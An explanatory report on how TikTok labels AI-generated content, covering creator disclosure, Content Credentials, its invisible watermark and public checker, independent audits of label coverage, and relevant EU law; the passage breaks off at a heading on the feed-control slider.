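# TikTok's invisible watermark and feed control for AI-generated content

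## TikTok's AI labels before November 2025 and what it then announced

TikTok is a short-video app where a recommendation algorithm chooses most of what users watch. A growing share of that is AI-generated content (which TikTok abbreviates to AIGC), meaning images, video or audio that people make or significantly alter with generative AI. On 19 November 2025, the company announced three measures to deal with it: an invisible watermark, a setting that lets users ask for more or less AIGC, and a $2 million fund for teaching people about AI. The watermark is a hidden signal meant to let TikTok recognise an AI-generated file even after someone has edited or reposted it. The watermark and the setting added to a labelling system that TikTok had been building since 2023, and it is hard to judge either without knowing how that system worked and where it failed.

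### The For You feed

TikTok opens on the For You feed, a stream of videos that differs from person to person. According to TikTok (2023), the system ranks videos by how likely a user is to be interested in them. It draws on what the user does (likes, shares, comments, follows), on information about the video such as captions, sounds and hashtags, and, with less weight, on settings such as language and country. Watching a longer video to the end counts as a strong sign of interest. Neither an account's follower count nor the success of its earlier videos is a direct factor.

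Most social networks start by asking new users whom they want to follow. TikTok's algorithm instead starts from implicit signals, such as how long someone watches a video, which leaves users with less explicit control (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*). This probably suits cheaply made AI video. A new account can reach a large audience if its clips hold attention, and a viewer who watches a strange clip twice to work out whether it is real may well prompt the algorithm to recommend more.

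### What creators had to disclose

TikTok's oldest source of AI labels is creators. In early 2023, the company added a rule to its Community Guidelines requiring anyone who posts AI-generated content with realistic images, audio or video to disclose it. TikTok had no dedicated tool for this until September 2023, when it introduced one that adds a standard, visible AI label to a post (*New labels for disclosing AI-generated content*, 2023). Creators may use the tool on anything that AI has completely generated or significantly edited, realistic or not. They may instead disclose with their own sticker or caption, which satisfies the rule but leaves the post without the standard label.

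TikTok's rule requires labels only on AI-generated content that looks realistic. Guidelines that took effect in May 2024 defined this as content that would lead someone to believe that the person shown is real or that the event took place (TikTok, 2024). *TikTok will automatically label AI-generated posts using Adobe's Content Credentials* (Goldman, 2024) reports the company's statement that cartoon-style AI video falls outside the rule. TikTok has since shortened the text, but the scope looks much the same. In a newer version quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks platforms' terms, TikTok asks for clear labelling where AI or editing realistically depicts people or scenes. Much AI-generated content can therefore appear on TikTok unlabelled without breaking any rule. Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, a case study from a non-profit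 that writes guidelines for AI media, lists where to draw this line among the difficulties TikTok faced.

Under its 2024 guidelines, TikTok banned some AI-generated content even when it was labeled, including fake crisis events, public figures shown making endorsements they never made, and the likeness of anyone under 18.

By May 2024, more than 37 million creators had used the labelling tool at least once, according to TikTok's *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024). The figure doesn't show how many AI-generated posts went up without a label, and Goldman wrote at the time that it was unclear how well TikTok enforced the rule.

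### Labels that TikTok adds itself

In the same week of September 2023, TikTok began testing an "AI-generated" label that it planned to apply automatically to content its systems detected as AI-made or AI-edited, because it did not want to rely on creators alone. It chose the wording after research by David Rand of MIT found that people across demographic groups widely understand the term "AI generated". TikTok also renamed its AI effects so that each had "AI" in its name.

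TikTok can easily label content that people make inside the app automatically, because it knows which effect they used. For other content, it needs detection. TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* lists "proactive technologies", tips from experts and fact-checkers, searches for clips or keywords already associated with AI-generated content, and user reports as parts of its enforcement. It does not explain how the technologies work. Detection models generally check the picture or sound for traces of AI generation. Their main advantage is that they need no help from the creator or the maker of the AI tool, but their results are estimates, and they can miss fakes or flag real footage.

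### Content Credentials and how they get lost

The remaining labels depend on the companies that make AI tools. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Adobe co-founded, publishes an open standard called Content Credentials. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares a credential to a tamper-evident packet that travels with a file.

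Suppose someone generates a video with a tool that supports the standard. As C2PA explains the process, roughly this happens:

1. The tool writes a set of statements about the file: when and how it came into being, what edits followed, and which steps an AI system performed. A field called digitalSourceType marks the AI steps.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the content, a short string that no longer matches if anyone alters the content, however slightly.
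3. It signs the whole packet with a private key and usually embeds it in the file.
4. Software that later receives the file recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the matching public key, and looks up whether the signer is on a list of trusted ones.

If the checks succeed and the packet records AI generation, a platform can label the post immediately, without guessing. The platform learns where the file came from, but C2PA cautions that a valid credential does not show that the content is true.

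TikTok began reading Content Credentials on uploaded images and videos on 9 May 2024 and described itself as the first video-sharing platform to do so. It also promised to attach credentials to TikTok content so that other platforms could recognise AI-generated videos downloaded from it. The company warned at launch that automatic labels might increase slowly, because the method only works on files that carry the metadata. Goldman named Adobe, OpenAI (for DALL-E images), Microsoft and the voice-cloning start-up Respeecher as companies that attached that metadata in May 2024. TikTok was using the standard to label AI-generated content, but Dana Rao, then general counsel of Adobe, one of the standard's main backers, told Goldman that it was for people who want to prove their work is authentic, rather than for identifying all AI-generated content.

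The bigger weakness is that a video can lose its credentials. A credential is metadata stored in the file alongside the picture and sound, and ordinarily nothing in the pixels refers to it. When an editing app exports a video, or a platform re-encodes an upload to make it smaller, the software decodes the picture and sound and writes them into a new file. If the software does not support Content Credentials, it often fails to copy the credential. *Durable Content Credentials*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, gives this lack of support as one reason platforms remove the data. The group's *Frequently-asked questions* notes that a screenshot loses it too. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) adds resizing and changes of file format as causes.

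Sometimes the content changes but the metadata stays the same. For example, editing software that doesn't support the standard might crop the frame and keep the old metadata. Software can then detect from the mismatched hash that the file was changed, but the credential no longer verifies what the file now contains.

Removing a credential takes no skill or bad intentions. Someone who saves a clip from one app, trims it and posts it on another may strip the credential without knowing that it existed. Because using Content Credentials is voluntary, software can't tell from a missing credential whether a video is AI-generated and lost it or is a phone recording that never had one. C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials begins with "Maybe". When the metadata is gone, TikTok must again rely on the poster's honesty and its own detection models.

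C2PA's remedy was to store a copy of the credential in an online database. A tool can hide a watermark in the content that leads back to the copy, or a platform can find the copy through a fingerprint, a code that software computes from the content itself. Rao described the combination of metadata, watermark and fingerprint to Goldman in May 2024, about a year and a half before TikTok announced its own watermark.

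### The autumn of 2025

What had changed in the meantime was the amount of AI video. In late September 2025 Meta opened Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos inside its Meta AI app. Users could make a clip from scratch or remix someone else's, then cross-post it to Instagram and Facebook, according to Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025). OpenAI followed on 30 September with Sora, an iPhone app that joined its new video generator to a scrolling feed. At first it was open by invitation only, in the United States and Canada. Axios' *Meta and OpenAI lean into social AI video* (2025) describes its "cameo" feature: users record a short video of themselves, repeating numbers and turning their heads, and can afterwards put their own likeness into AI-generated scenes. (The app itself did not last. OpenAI closed it on 26 April 2026, as the company records in OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora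 discontinuation*.)

In principle, Sora videos should have been easy for TikTok to recognise. OpenAI stated in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that every video carried a visible watermark at launch and that all embedded C2PA metadata. A user of the forum LessWrong tested the metadata and concluded in *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* that the C2PA statement was false. Even if OpenAI was right, the metadata would have helped only with files that reached TikTok intact.

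Critics already called much of this material "AI slop", a pejorative term for cheap AI-generated content that people post in bulk. The Guardian report *TikTok to let users control number of AI videos on feeds* (Milmo, 2025) describes it as often nonsensical or surreal, and links the surge in AI content to Sora and Google's video generator Veo 3. The Guardian had found in August that nearly one in ten of the fastest-growing YouTube channels showed only AI-generated content. Pinterest had also faced complaints that slop was drowning out authentic images, according to Engadget's *TikTok will let users tone down the amount of AI content*.

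TikTok already had many AI-generated videos before Sora launched as an app. When the Associated Press covered the launch, the political scientist Jose Marichal described his feeds on TikTok and other sites as already full of AI videos, from a house cat riding a wild animal past a doorbell camera to invented reports of natural disasters. O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*, reported that Marichal worried about what happens when such videos dominate what people see, because people need mostly true information to govern themselves. OpenAI listed "sloptimized feeds" among its concerns at the launch.

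The cat and the fake disaster are different problems. Most people lose little by briefly believing the cat is real. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *Good news on the AI slop front. No, really!*, point out that a lot of slop does no acute harm and breaks no platform rule, but does damage through its volume. Letting users choose to see less of it suits that problem better than removing posts one by one. Deception calls for labels that stay on. Silverman and Mantzarlis mention an AI-generated YouTube video, supposedly satire and probably made with Sora, about a family in Germany living on 6,000 euros a month in welfare. Someone reposted it as real on TikTok, where it drew 1.7 million views and many racist comments.

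### The announcement of 19 November

TikTok presented its plans at its European Trust and Safety Forum in Dublin, according to RTÉ's *TikTok testing AI content control tool for users in feed*, and published them the same day in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025). The British version of the page has the same text but is dated 24 November, which is why sources give two different dates.

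Of the three measures, only the $2 million AI literacy fund started immediately. It pays experts such as the non-profit Girls Who Code to make videos about AI for the For You feed. TikTok also announced that it had become a sponsor of the Partnership on AI and was joining two of its steering committees. It had already backed the Partnership's framework for synthetic media since 2023.

TikTok said that labels may disappear when people edit content or upload it again elsewhere. To address this, it said it would start adding invisible watermarks "over the coming weeks" to AI-generated content from its own tools, such as AI Editor Pro, and to uploads that arrive with Content Credentials. Only TikTok would be able to read the watermarks. The company called the watermarking a test in one paragraph and described it more like a rollout in another, so it is unclear how much it was committing to.

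TikTok was clearer about the feed control, which it said it would "start testing" in the coming weeks. The setting would appear in the Manage Topics menu, where users already adjust how much dance or sport they see. It ranges from "see less" to "see more", with no way to block AI-generated content altogether. Milmo reported that worldwide introduction would follow the test, but TikTok's own post gave no date for anything after it.

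## How the invisible watermark works and who can read it

TikTok's invisible watermark is embedded in a video's picture and sound, so it can survive when an editing app drops the video's Content Credentials. The company calls it VeraDura, a name that appeared in press reports in November 2026, a year after the original announcement.

### Hiding bits in a picture

An invisible watermarking system has an embedder and a detector. The embedder changes a video's pixels very slightly so that together they carry a short string of bits (ones and zeros). The detector takes a video, which may be a badly compressed copy of a copy, and works out which string it carries. Audio watermarking works the same way, except that the embedder changes the waveform. Meta, which watermarks videos on its own platforms, published an engineering account of the technique in 2025.

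The string survives because the embedder hides it many times over. A vertical HD frame has about two million pixels. If a system divided them evenly among 64 bits, each bit would get more than 32,000 pixels, and later frames could repeat the same bits. Compression blurs the signal in many of those pixels and cropping removes others, but the detector can often still tell from the rest whether a bit was more likely a one or a zero. (Real systems let the bits overlap instead of giving each its own patch, but the principle is the same.)

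Researchers have been hiding data in images like this since the 1990s. Older methods changed an image's frequencies according to a fixed formula and worked well on still images, but Meta considers them too fragile for social media, where people crop, rotate and filter what they post. Newer systems such as VideoSeal use neural networks. Developers train the embedder and the detector together, and software crops, resizes and compresses the watermarked video before it reaches the detector. The training rewards correctly recovered bits and penalises visible changes, so the embedder learns to put the signal where ordinary edits don't destroy it.

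This is expensive to do for every video on a large platform, and compression is one of the hardest parts. Video encoders make files smaller by throwing away detail that viewers won't miss, such as an invisible watermark. Meta's first version raised the bandwidth needed to watch a video by around 20%. Meta reduced the increase by watermarking only selected frames.

The watermark was also sometimes visible. Meta's engineers noticed flaws in videos that standard quality metrics had scored highly, so they had people inspect videos by eye and adjusted the settings until the flaws went away.

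Embedding the watermark also takes computing time. Meta tried running the embedder on graphics processors (GPUs), the usual hardware for neural networks. But its GPUs could not encode video, so Meta had to send each frame back to an ordinary processor (CPU), and loading the model took up much of the remaining time. On CPUs alone, the job at first took more than twice as long. After tuning, it came within 5% of the GPU time, and Meta could run several jobs at once on the same machine without slowing them down.

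It is hard to say how much of this applies to TikTok, which did not explain the design when it announced the watermark. The summary of *Robust AIGC Provenance with Invisible Watermarking*, a talk by TikTok's Haoqi Wu scheduled for a developers' conference on 9 July 2026, describes a system that embeds information in the pixels and is far more robust than metadata against cropping, compression, changes of resolution and posting on social media. That fits the general technique, but the summary does not give the length of the string, the strength of the signal or how often the detector is wrong.

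### Why a detector sometimes finds a watermark that isn't there

Error rates matter because TikTok handles so many videos. A typical detector produces a string of bits for any video, even one without a watermark. An unwatermarked video's string is more or less random, and will occasionally match the platform's by chance.

Suppose a platform marks all its AI-generated videos with the same string, say 32 bits long. A random string has a 1 in 2^32 chance of matching it exactly, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. But editing and compression often flip a few bits, so requiring an exact match would miss many marked videos. The platform might therefore accept strings with up to two wrong bits. One string has no wrong bits, 32 have one, and 496 have two (32 × 31 / 2). That makes 529 acceptable strings, which raises the probability of a false match to 529 in 2^32, or about 1 in 8.1 million.

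Steel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that people publish about 117 million posts a day on TikTok. If the detector checked all of them and none carried a watermark, the platform could expect the following:

| Length of string | Wrong bits accepted | Strings that count as a match | False matches per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 32 bits | 2 | 529 | 14 |
| 32 bits | 3 | 5,489 | 150 |
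| 64 bits | 10 | about 184 billion | 1 |

Exact matching would produce a false match about once every five weeks, and accepting two wrong bits would produce 14 a day. That is very few out of 117 million, but any of them could put an AI label on someone's genuine recording. With a longer string of 64 bits, the platform could accept ten wrong bits and still expect only about one false match a day. Meta gives "more than 64 bits" as an example of what an invisible watermark can carry, so a string of that length is realistic.

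The calculation assumes that only one string is valid. If a platform gave each video its own number to look up its history later, many strings would be valid. With a million valid 32-bit strings, even exact matching would produce around 27,000 false matches a day. A system that identifies individual files therefore needs a much longer string than a system that only labels them "made with our AI".

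### A file that TikTok recognises

If someone uses AI Editor Pro, one of TikTok's own AI tools, to make a realistic clip of a flooded street, TikTok labels the post straight away, writes a Content Credential into the file and hides its watermark in the picture.

A second user downloads the clip, which should still carry its credential because TikTok (2024) planned for credentials to stay on downloaded files. The user trims the clip in an editing app, which removes the credential, and uploads it from another account without an AI label. TikTok finds no metadata in the upload, but its detector still finds the watermark, so TikTok can restore the AI label.

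According to Wu, TikTok already identifies re-uploaded files from its own tools this way, and watermarks millions of items a day. That would equal at least a few per cent of daily posts, although people probably don't post everything they generate.

Wu says the watermark can also be used to retrieve lost C2PA manifests, the signed records inside Content Credentials. C2PA had proposed a similar remedy for its own standard. If TikTok recovered the manifest for the stripped flood clip, it would know how the clip was made, not just that AI was involved. Wu says only that the watermark can do this, so it is less clear whether TikTok already uses it this way.

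TikTok can in principle also watermark files made with other companies' tools. If a generator attaches Content Credentials and they are intact at the first upload, TikTok reads them, labels the post and, under the November 2025 plan, adds its own watermark. This would be the most useful part of the scheme, because the watermark is more durable than the credentials and would keep later copies recognisable if the credentials were lost. However, Wu's summary mentions only content from TikTok's own tools, and it's uncertain whether TikTok has started to watermark content from other companies' tools.

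It is also unclear when the watermarking started. TikTok had promised the first watermarks within weeks of November 2025. On 10 March 2026, it still presented "more advanced AIGC labelling technologies" as news in a version of the announcement for sub-Saharan Africa (TikTok, 2026), though it may just have reused the old text. Wu's summary suggests that the system was running on a large scale by the summer.

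### A file that escapes

Suppose the flood clip comes from another company's generator, and an editing app strips its credential before the creator posts it anywhere. The clip also reaches TikTok without a TikTok watermark, because TikTok has never handled the file before.

The clip may still contain a watermark from the company that made the generator. Google, for example, puts one called SynthID into content from its AI tools. But TikTok did not mention reading other companies' watermarks in its announcement. Unless the creator discloses that it is AI-generated or TikTok's detection models catch it, the clip goes up without a label, as do copies that other people make of it.

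TikTok's plan for watermarks does not mention posts that creators label as AI-generated themselves or that detection models flag. If TikTok doesn't watermark these posts, someone can still download one and repost it without the label.

TikTok may have a good reason to restrict the watermark to files with a known origin. Detection models and creators are sometimes wrong, and if TikTok watermarked a genuine recording by mistake, every later copy would carry the error. But the restriction also means that the watermark mostly preserves what TikTok was already sure of at the first upload. It helps little with videos TikTok had to guess about, and not at all with those it missed.

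### "Only we can read"

TikTok described the watermark as one that "only we can read" and said this makes it harder for others to remove. That is reasonable, since secrecy gives people who want to tamper with the watermark less information. It also makes forgery harder. Someone who could write the watermark could add it to a genuine video and have the video labelled as AI-generated. Still, people can remove invisible watermarks, and there is no reason to think that TikTok's is an exception.

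*TikTok上线AI深度伪造检测工具，为创造者推出“肖像检测”功能* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 that draws on TikTok's press release, describes VeraDura as more persistent and harder to remove. If the comparison is with Content Credentials, that is a modest claim, because people often strip those by accident.

Because TikTok keeps the watermark secret, nobody else can use it. If the flood clip from AI Editor Pro ends up on Instagram without its credential, Meta can't read TikTok's mark and has to work out for itself whether the clip is AI-generated. A journalist who receives the clip in a chat group has the same problem. Researchers also can't measure how often the detector fails. By contrast, when TikTok adopted Content Credentials in 2024, it said anyone would be able to use C2PA's Verify tool to identify AI-generated content from TikTok. The watermark is more durable than that metadata, but in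 its original form only TikTok could read it.

European law pulls in the direction of openness. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that it is detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. As far as technically feasible, the marking has to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with a grace period for systems that were on the market before then. (The European Commission had originally proposed that this period should last until February 2027.)

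The machine-readable mark required by Article 50(2) can be completely invisible to viewers. The Act deals with the visible disclosure of deepfakes separately, in Article 50(4). Kitson (2026), in *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*, does not distinguish the two duties and summarises the Act as requiring clear labelling of synthetic content. The marking duty falls on whoever provides the generator, so TikTok has to mark what its own generators produce, but Article 50(2) does not oblige it to look for marks in videos that users upload from elsewhere. The flood clip that escaped would therefore escape under this rule too, even if the company that made it had complied fully.

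Neither of TikTok's two signals meets all the requirements by itself. Content Credentials are interoperable, since any company can read them, but they are not robust. The watermark is more robust but hardly interoperable, because only TikTok can read it. Using both probably brings TikTok closer to compliance, and Wu's summary presents watermarking as a way to comply with new rules on AI-generated content.

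### The public checker

On 19 November 2026, exactly a year after the original announcement, TikTok presented a tool that lets outsiders check a file for its watermark. Elia (2026) reports in *TikTok lanza un detector de vídeos creados con su propia IA* that the event took place in London and the tool launched the following day. At the same time, TikTok announced a wider rollout of a tool that helps people find AI-generated videos of themselves.

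The checker is a page in TikTok's online Transparency Center. It is free and requires no TikTok account (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls*). Users upload an image of up to 20 MB, or a video or sound file of up to 100 MB, and the software looks for two signals, Content Credentials and VeraDura. According to Kitson, TikTok says it deletes uploads immediately after the check and does not train AI on them.

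The checker recognises content from TikTok and from other apps made by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok: the video editor CapCut, the photo editor Hypic, and Dreamina and Pippit, which generate images and videos. It does not cover other companies' tools. Phelippeaux (2026) also notes this limit in *TikTok dévoile deux nouveaux outils de détection d’IA générative*.

TikTok's description of the watermark as one that "only we can read" is no longer quite true. Outsiders still can't run the detector themselves, but they can now ask TikTok for the result. Google similarly used its SynthID detector internally at first, opened it to journalists and early testers in 2025, and then built it into Gemini, Chrome and Search, according to the EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters. Both companies gave up some of the protection that secrecy offers so that other people could check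 for the watermarks.

Being able to check a file on a web page is a real improvement for a journalist with one suspicious clip. It is less useful to another platform, which would need to check millions of uploads automatically. The launch reports don't include error rates, but researchers could now measure some of them by uploading files whose origin they know.

A positive result means that a ByteDance tool very probably generated or edited the file, but it doesn't show how extensive the edit was or whether anyone meant to deceive. As Elia points out, a historical reconstruction or an educational video can use AI openly.

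A user learns very little from a negative result. The file could be a genuine recording, but it could also come from another company's generator, or from a ByteDance tool and have since lost both signals. In an invented example, a newsroom checks 1,000 suspicious videos, of which 300 are AI-generated. ByteDance's tools made 60 of those, and the checker detects 50 of them. The other 950 videos come back negative, and 250 of them are AI-generated. A video therefore had a 30% chance of being AI-generated before the check, and still has a 26% chance after a negative result.

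The checker may even miss files whose metadata records their origin. Kitson describes the metadata it reads as coming from ByteDance's own apps. If that is right, a video from another company's generator with intact Content Credentials would come back negative, while C2PA's Verify tool would identify it.

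## How much AI-generated content TikTok labels

TikTok's published total of AI-generated videos labelled on the platform is growing fast. TikTok put it at over 1.3 billion in November 2025, when it announced the watermark. C2PA (2026), which had just admitted TikTok to its steering committee, put it at over 3 billion in July 2026. In November 2026, Phelippeaux reported from TikTok's forum that the company had identified and categorised more than 5 billion videos since 2023. If the three figures count the same thing, TikTok and its creators added about 7 million labels a day up to July and about 17 million a day after that.

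A total like this doesn't show what share of AI-generated posts carry an AI label, because TikTok did not give the number of AI-generated posts with its totals. If people upload 20 million AI-generated videos a day, 17 million labels would cover 85% of them, compared with 28% if they upload 60 million. Both are possible on a platform with around 117 million posts a day. The share could have fallen while the total rose, if AI-generated posts increased faster than labels.

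The totals also combine creators' labels with TikTok's own, so they are little help in judging how well TikTok recognises AI-generated content by itself. Independent researchers have tried to measure both.

### What AI Forensics found in 2025

In June 2025, AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms, searched TikTok from Spain, Germany and Poland for ordinary hashtags such as #health, #history and #trump. It examined the top 30 results for each search. Two people judged whether each video contained AI-generated imagery from the picture alone, without seeing labels or captions. About a quarter of the results did, according to *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025). In the first round, 58% of that content had neither an AI label nor a disclosure in its caption or hashtags. Ten days later, the figure was 41%.

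The 41% may be a mistake. For the second round, the same report gives figures of 62% in Spain, 45% in Germany and 23% in Poland for posts with a label or disclosure, so probably more than half of the content was unlabelled in that round too.

Creators had added all but one of the labels. TikTok's exemption for unrealistic content probably explains only a small part of the gap, because over 80% of the AI-generated content was photorealistic. Some of it showed absurd scenes, such as politicians as toddlers, which the rule may or may not cover. Only 17% of videos that mixed AI-generated and real footage were labelled or disclosed, compared with 53% of videos made entirely with AI.

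The follow-up looked at accounts that post almost nothing but AI-generated videos, often with automated tools. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Accounts*, monitored 354 of them for a month from mid-August. Because they treated everything from these accounts as AI-generated, they could check labels on about 25,000 posts without judging each one by eye:

| Label or disclosure | Share of posts |
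|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| AI label added by the creator | 30.3% |
| Disclosure in the description only | 11.7% |
| AI label added by TikTok | 1.4% |
| Hidden marker apparently meaning "not AI" | 1.2% |

The last row is based on the researchers' interpretation of a field in TikTok's metadata. If they are right, TikTok's systems wrongly cleared almost as many of these posts as they labelled. Only 10% of the creators' accounts labelled their posts consistently, and about 30% never labelled them.

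The researchers found these accounts through a For You feed that had adapted to their interest in AI-generated content, and they acknowledge that this skewed the sample. Still, accounts that post AI-generated videos every day should be among the easier ones to detect. In July 2026, TikTok said it would test better detection of accounts dedicated to AI-generated spam about politics, finance or medicine, according to Social Media Today.

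### Uploading files known to be AI-generated

A researcher who finds an unlabelled AI video in the feed can't easily tell whether the video lost its metadata before it reached TikTok or TikTok ignored metadata that was still there. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, avoided this problem by posting AI-generated files itself. For its first audit, published in October 2025, it made 516 posts on five platforms, which together labelled about a third of them. TikTok labelled only content from its own in-app tool, although it had been reading Content Credentials for more than a year. Some of the test files may not have carried these credentials. TikTok declined to comment on the record but did not dispute the findings.

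Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. TikTok labelled about a third. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half, and Instagram 15 of 105 images.

The companies that make AI generators shared the blame with the platforms. Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to files from its meta.ai generator, which would have left TikTok with none to read. Google had attached them more consistently since October, which may explain some of TikTok's improvement. The result also depended on which device Indicator used for the upload.

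### What EU law expects of platforms

TikTok's duties as a distributor of other people's videos come mainly from the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights.

Article 35(1)(k) of the DSA lists labelling as one way to do this. It covers generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appear authentic. Platforms should make such content "distinguishable through prominent markings" and give users an easy way to label it themselves.

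The DSA does not strictly require labels, since a platform may choose other measures if they are reasonable, proportionate and effective. But *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) argues that official guidance makes labelling a clear expectation. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that platforms label deepfakes clearly and keep the labels when people reshare them. TikTok has also signed the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which commits it to detecting manipulative AI-generated content and warning users about it. The DSA also obliges platforms to enforce their own terms, so TikTok has to apply its own labelling rule.

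None of this specifies what share of deepfakes TikTok must label, which detection methods it should use, or how it should deal with labels on genuine recordings.

The AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes doesn't apply to people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, who could be a large share of TikTok's users. This exemption makes platform labels more important.

The DSA also makes platforms report their moderation decisions to a public database. In principle, this could supply the missing numbers on coverage, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter it for labelling decisions. The database has a tag for synthetic media, but TikTok does not seem to use it.

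### The audit of September 2026

Rijsbosch and colleagues, from Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen, designed their audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube around these legal expectations. At the end of August 2026, they opened new accounts and searched each platform for 20 keywords. Fifteen related to systemic risks, such as "war", "migrants" and "politician", and five to AI, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". After removing duplicates and unsuitable posts, they had 10,722 posts.

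Of the TikTok posts in this material, 21% had a label. The share was 50% for posts found through AI keywords and 11% for those found through risk keywords. Like TikTok's own totals, these percentages don't show how much AI-generated content was unlabeled.

To find out, three of the researchers annotated a random sample of 500 posts by hand, 125 from each platform. They counted a post as generated or manipulated only if they saw clear signs of it. They then used the Commission's July 2026 guidelines on the AI Act to decide whether it was a deepfake. Under these guidelines, a deepfake can show anything that could plausibly exist, not only real people or events. A realistic video of an invented flood would qualify, but one of a dragon generally would not. When judging whether a post was a deepfake, the researchers imagined a viewer with little digital experience who watches the video once at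 normal speed.

The study identified 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the 400 posts found through risk keywords. Only 14 of those 43 (33%) carried a platform's AI label, added by either the creator or the platform. The deepfakes with view data had a median of 160,000 views.

The 33% covers all four platforms. TikTok contributed 100 of the 400 posts, so a figure for TikTok alone would be based on only a few deepfakes. If the 43 were a random sample of such deepfakes, the true combined rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 47%.

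The annotators probably also missed the most convincing fakes. They found no clear signs of AI in five posts that carried AI labels. If they also missed convincing fakes without labels, the sample can't show how many.

### What TikTok did with 17 test files

On 21 September, Rijsbosch and colleagues also ran an upload test. They asked each of ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and a hyperrealistic video of a person walking down the street. Some tools could make only one of the two, which left 17 files. The researchers posted them from an empty account and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours.

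TikTok labelled 10 of the 17 (59%). Instagram labelled 14 and X labelled 7, while YouTube labelled 5 of the 8 videos it could accept. Sorting TikTok's results by what each file contained gives a clearer picture of where it failed:

| Signals in the file | Files | Labelled by TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials that C2PA's Verify tool could read | 11 | 7 |
| Other AI metadata, but no verifiable credentials | 4 | 3 |
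| Only a visible watermark | 2 | 0 |

The four misses in the top row are the most surprising. They were an image from Adobe, an image from Runway, and an image and a video from OpenAI, all straight from the generator with their credentials intact. Instagram and X labelled both OpenAI files and the Runway image. The audit doesn't establish why TikTok didn't label them.

TikTok also planned to add its invisible watermark to uploads that carry a valid credential. If it fails to act on the credential at the first upload, it may also fail to add the watermark that would have identified later copies.

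TikTok did better than its published methods would suggest on files without verifiable credentials. It labelled an image from Meta AI and videos from Kling AI and HappyHorse, all of which contained simpler metadata. It may read that metadata, or its detection models may have recognised the content. The models can't be very sensitive, though, because all seven unlabelled files got past them as well, including two from Luma that bore a visible watermark. (It is possible that TikTok checks posts from an empty account less thoroughly.)

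Nobody had edited, compressed or reposted any of these files, so they were in the best possible condition for automatic labelling. TikTok could be labelling a smaller share of the AI-generated videos in its feed, because many videos there have already lost their metadata.

### Visible labels and downloads

All the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on TikTok and X were directly visible, compared with 82% on YouTube and 60% on Instagram. The rest appeared only in the post's description, where users have to click to find them. TikTok's labels also tell users whether the creator or the platform applied them.

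However, disclosures that creators write themselves can be less visible. In their June 2025 data, Stanusch and colleagues found that creators often put the disclosure in a long list of hashtags, which the app cuts off. In the follow-up, 85% of accounts that disclosed in the description did so within the first 80 characters, so most weren't trying to hide it.

Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their test posts to see which signals had survived. The platforms had removed most of the original metadata, although Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect those companies' signals. Only TikTok consistently attached new Content Credentials to posts it had labelled, as it had promised in 2024. YouTube did so for some posts. If someone downloads a labelled video from TikTok and uploads it unedited to Instagram, Instagram can read the new credential. This is useful while other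 platforms cannot read TikTok's watermark, but it doesn't help with posts TikTok failed to label.

### Why these studies don't add up to a trend

The upload tests are not directly comparable because they used different files. TikTok labelled only its own content in October 2025, a third of files in March 2026 and 59% in September. Indicator's March test covered tools from three companies, whereas the September test by Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten tools, including ByteDance's own CapCut. In September, TikTok labelled three of the five files from Indicator's three companies, but five files are too few to show whether it had improved. The results of both tests also depend on which metadata the generators attached at the time.

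The studies of the feed are also hard to compare. AI Forensics looked at search results and automated accounts in 2025, and counted captions and hashtags as disclosure. The 2026 audit looked at deepfakes under chosen keywords, and its 33% figure combines four platforms and counts only platform labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues warn against reading their results as platform-wide rates, because they used few posts, the keywords may have influenced what the algorithms recommended, and all the uploads came from one account within a short time. They also didn't study how often platforms remove deepfakes instead of labelling them, though three of the deepfakes they had found on TikTok were gone within a few weeks.

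TikTok very likely adds many more labels itself than it did in mid-2025. In June 2025, creators had added all but one of the labels that AI Forensics found on TikTok. In the 2026 audit, creators had added 37% and TikTok had added the rest. Differences in method alone probably don't explain a change this large. If anything, the AI keywords should have raised the creators' share, because people who write "madewithai" under a video seem more likely than most to label it. Nobody outside the company can say what share of AI-generated posts TikTok still misses.

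## The feed control, the literacy fund and their reception

The feed control lets people ask TikTok to recommend less AI-generated content, or more of it, whereas AI labels identify such content only after TikTok has recommended it.

### How the slider works

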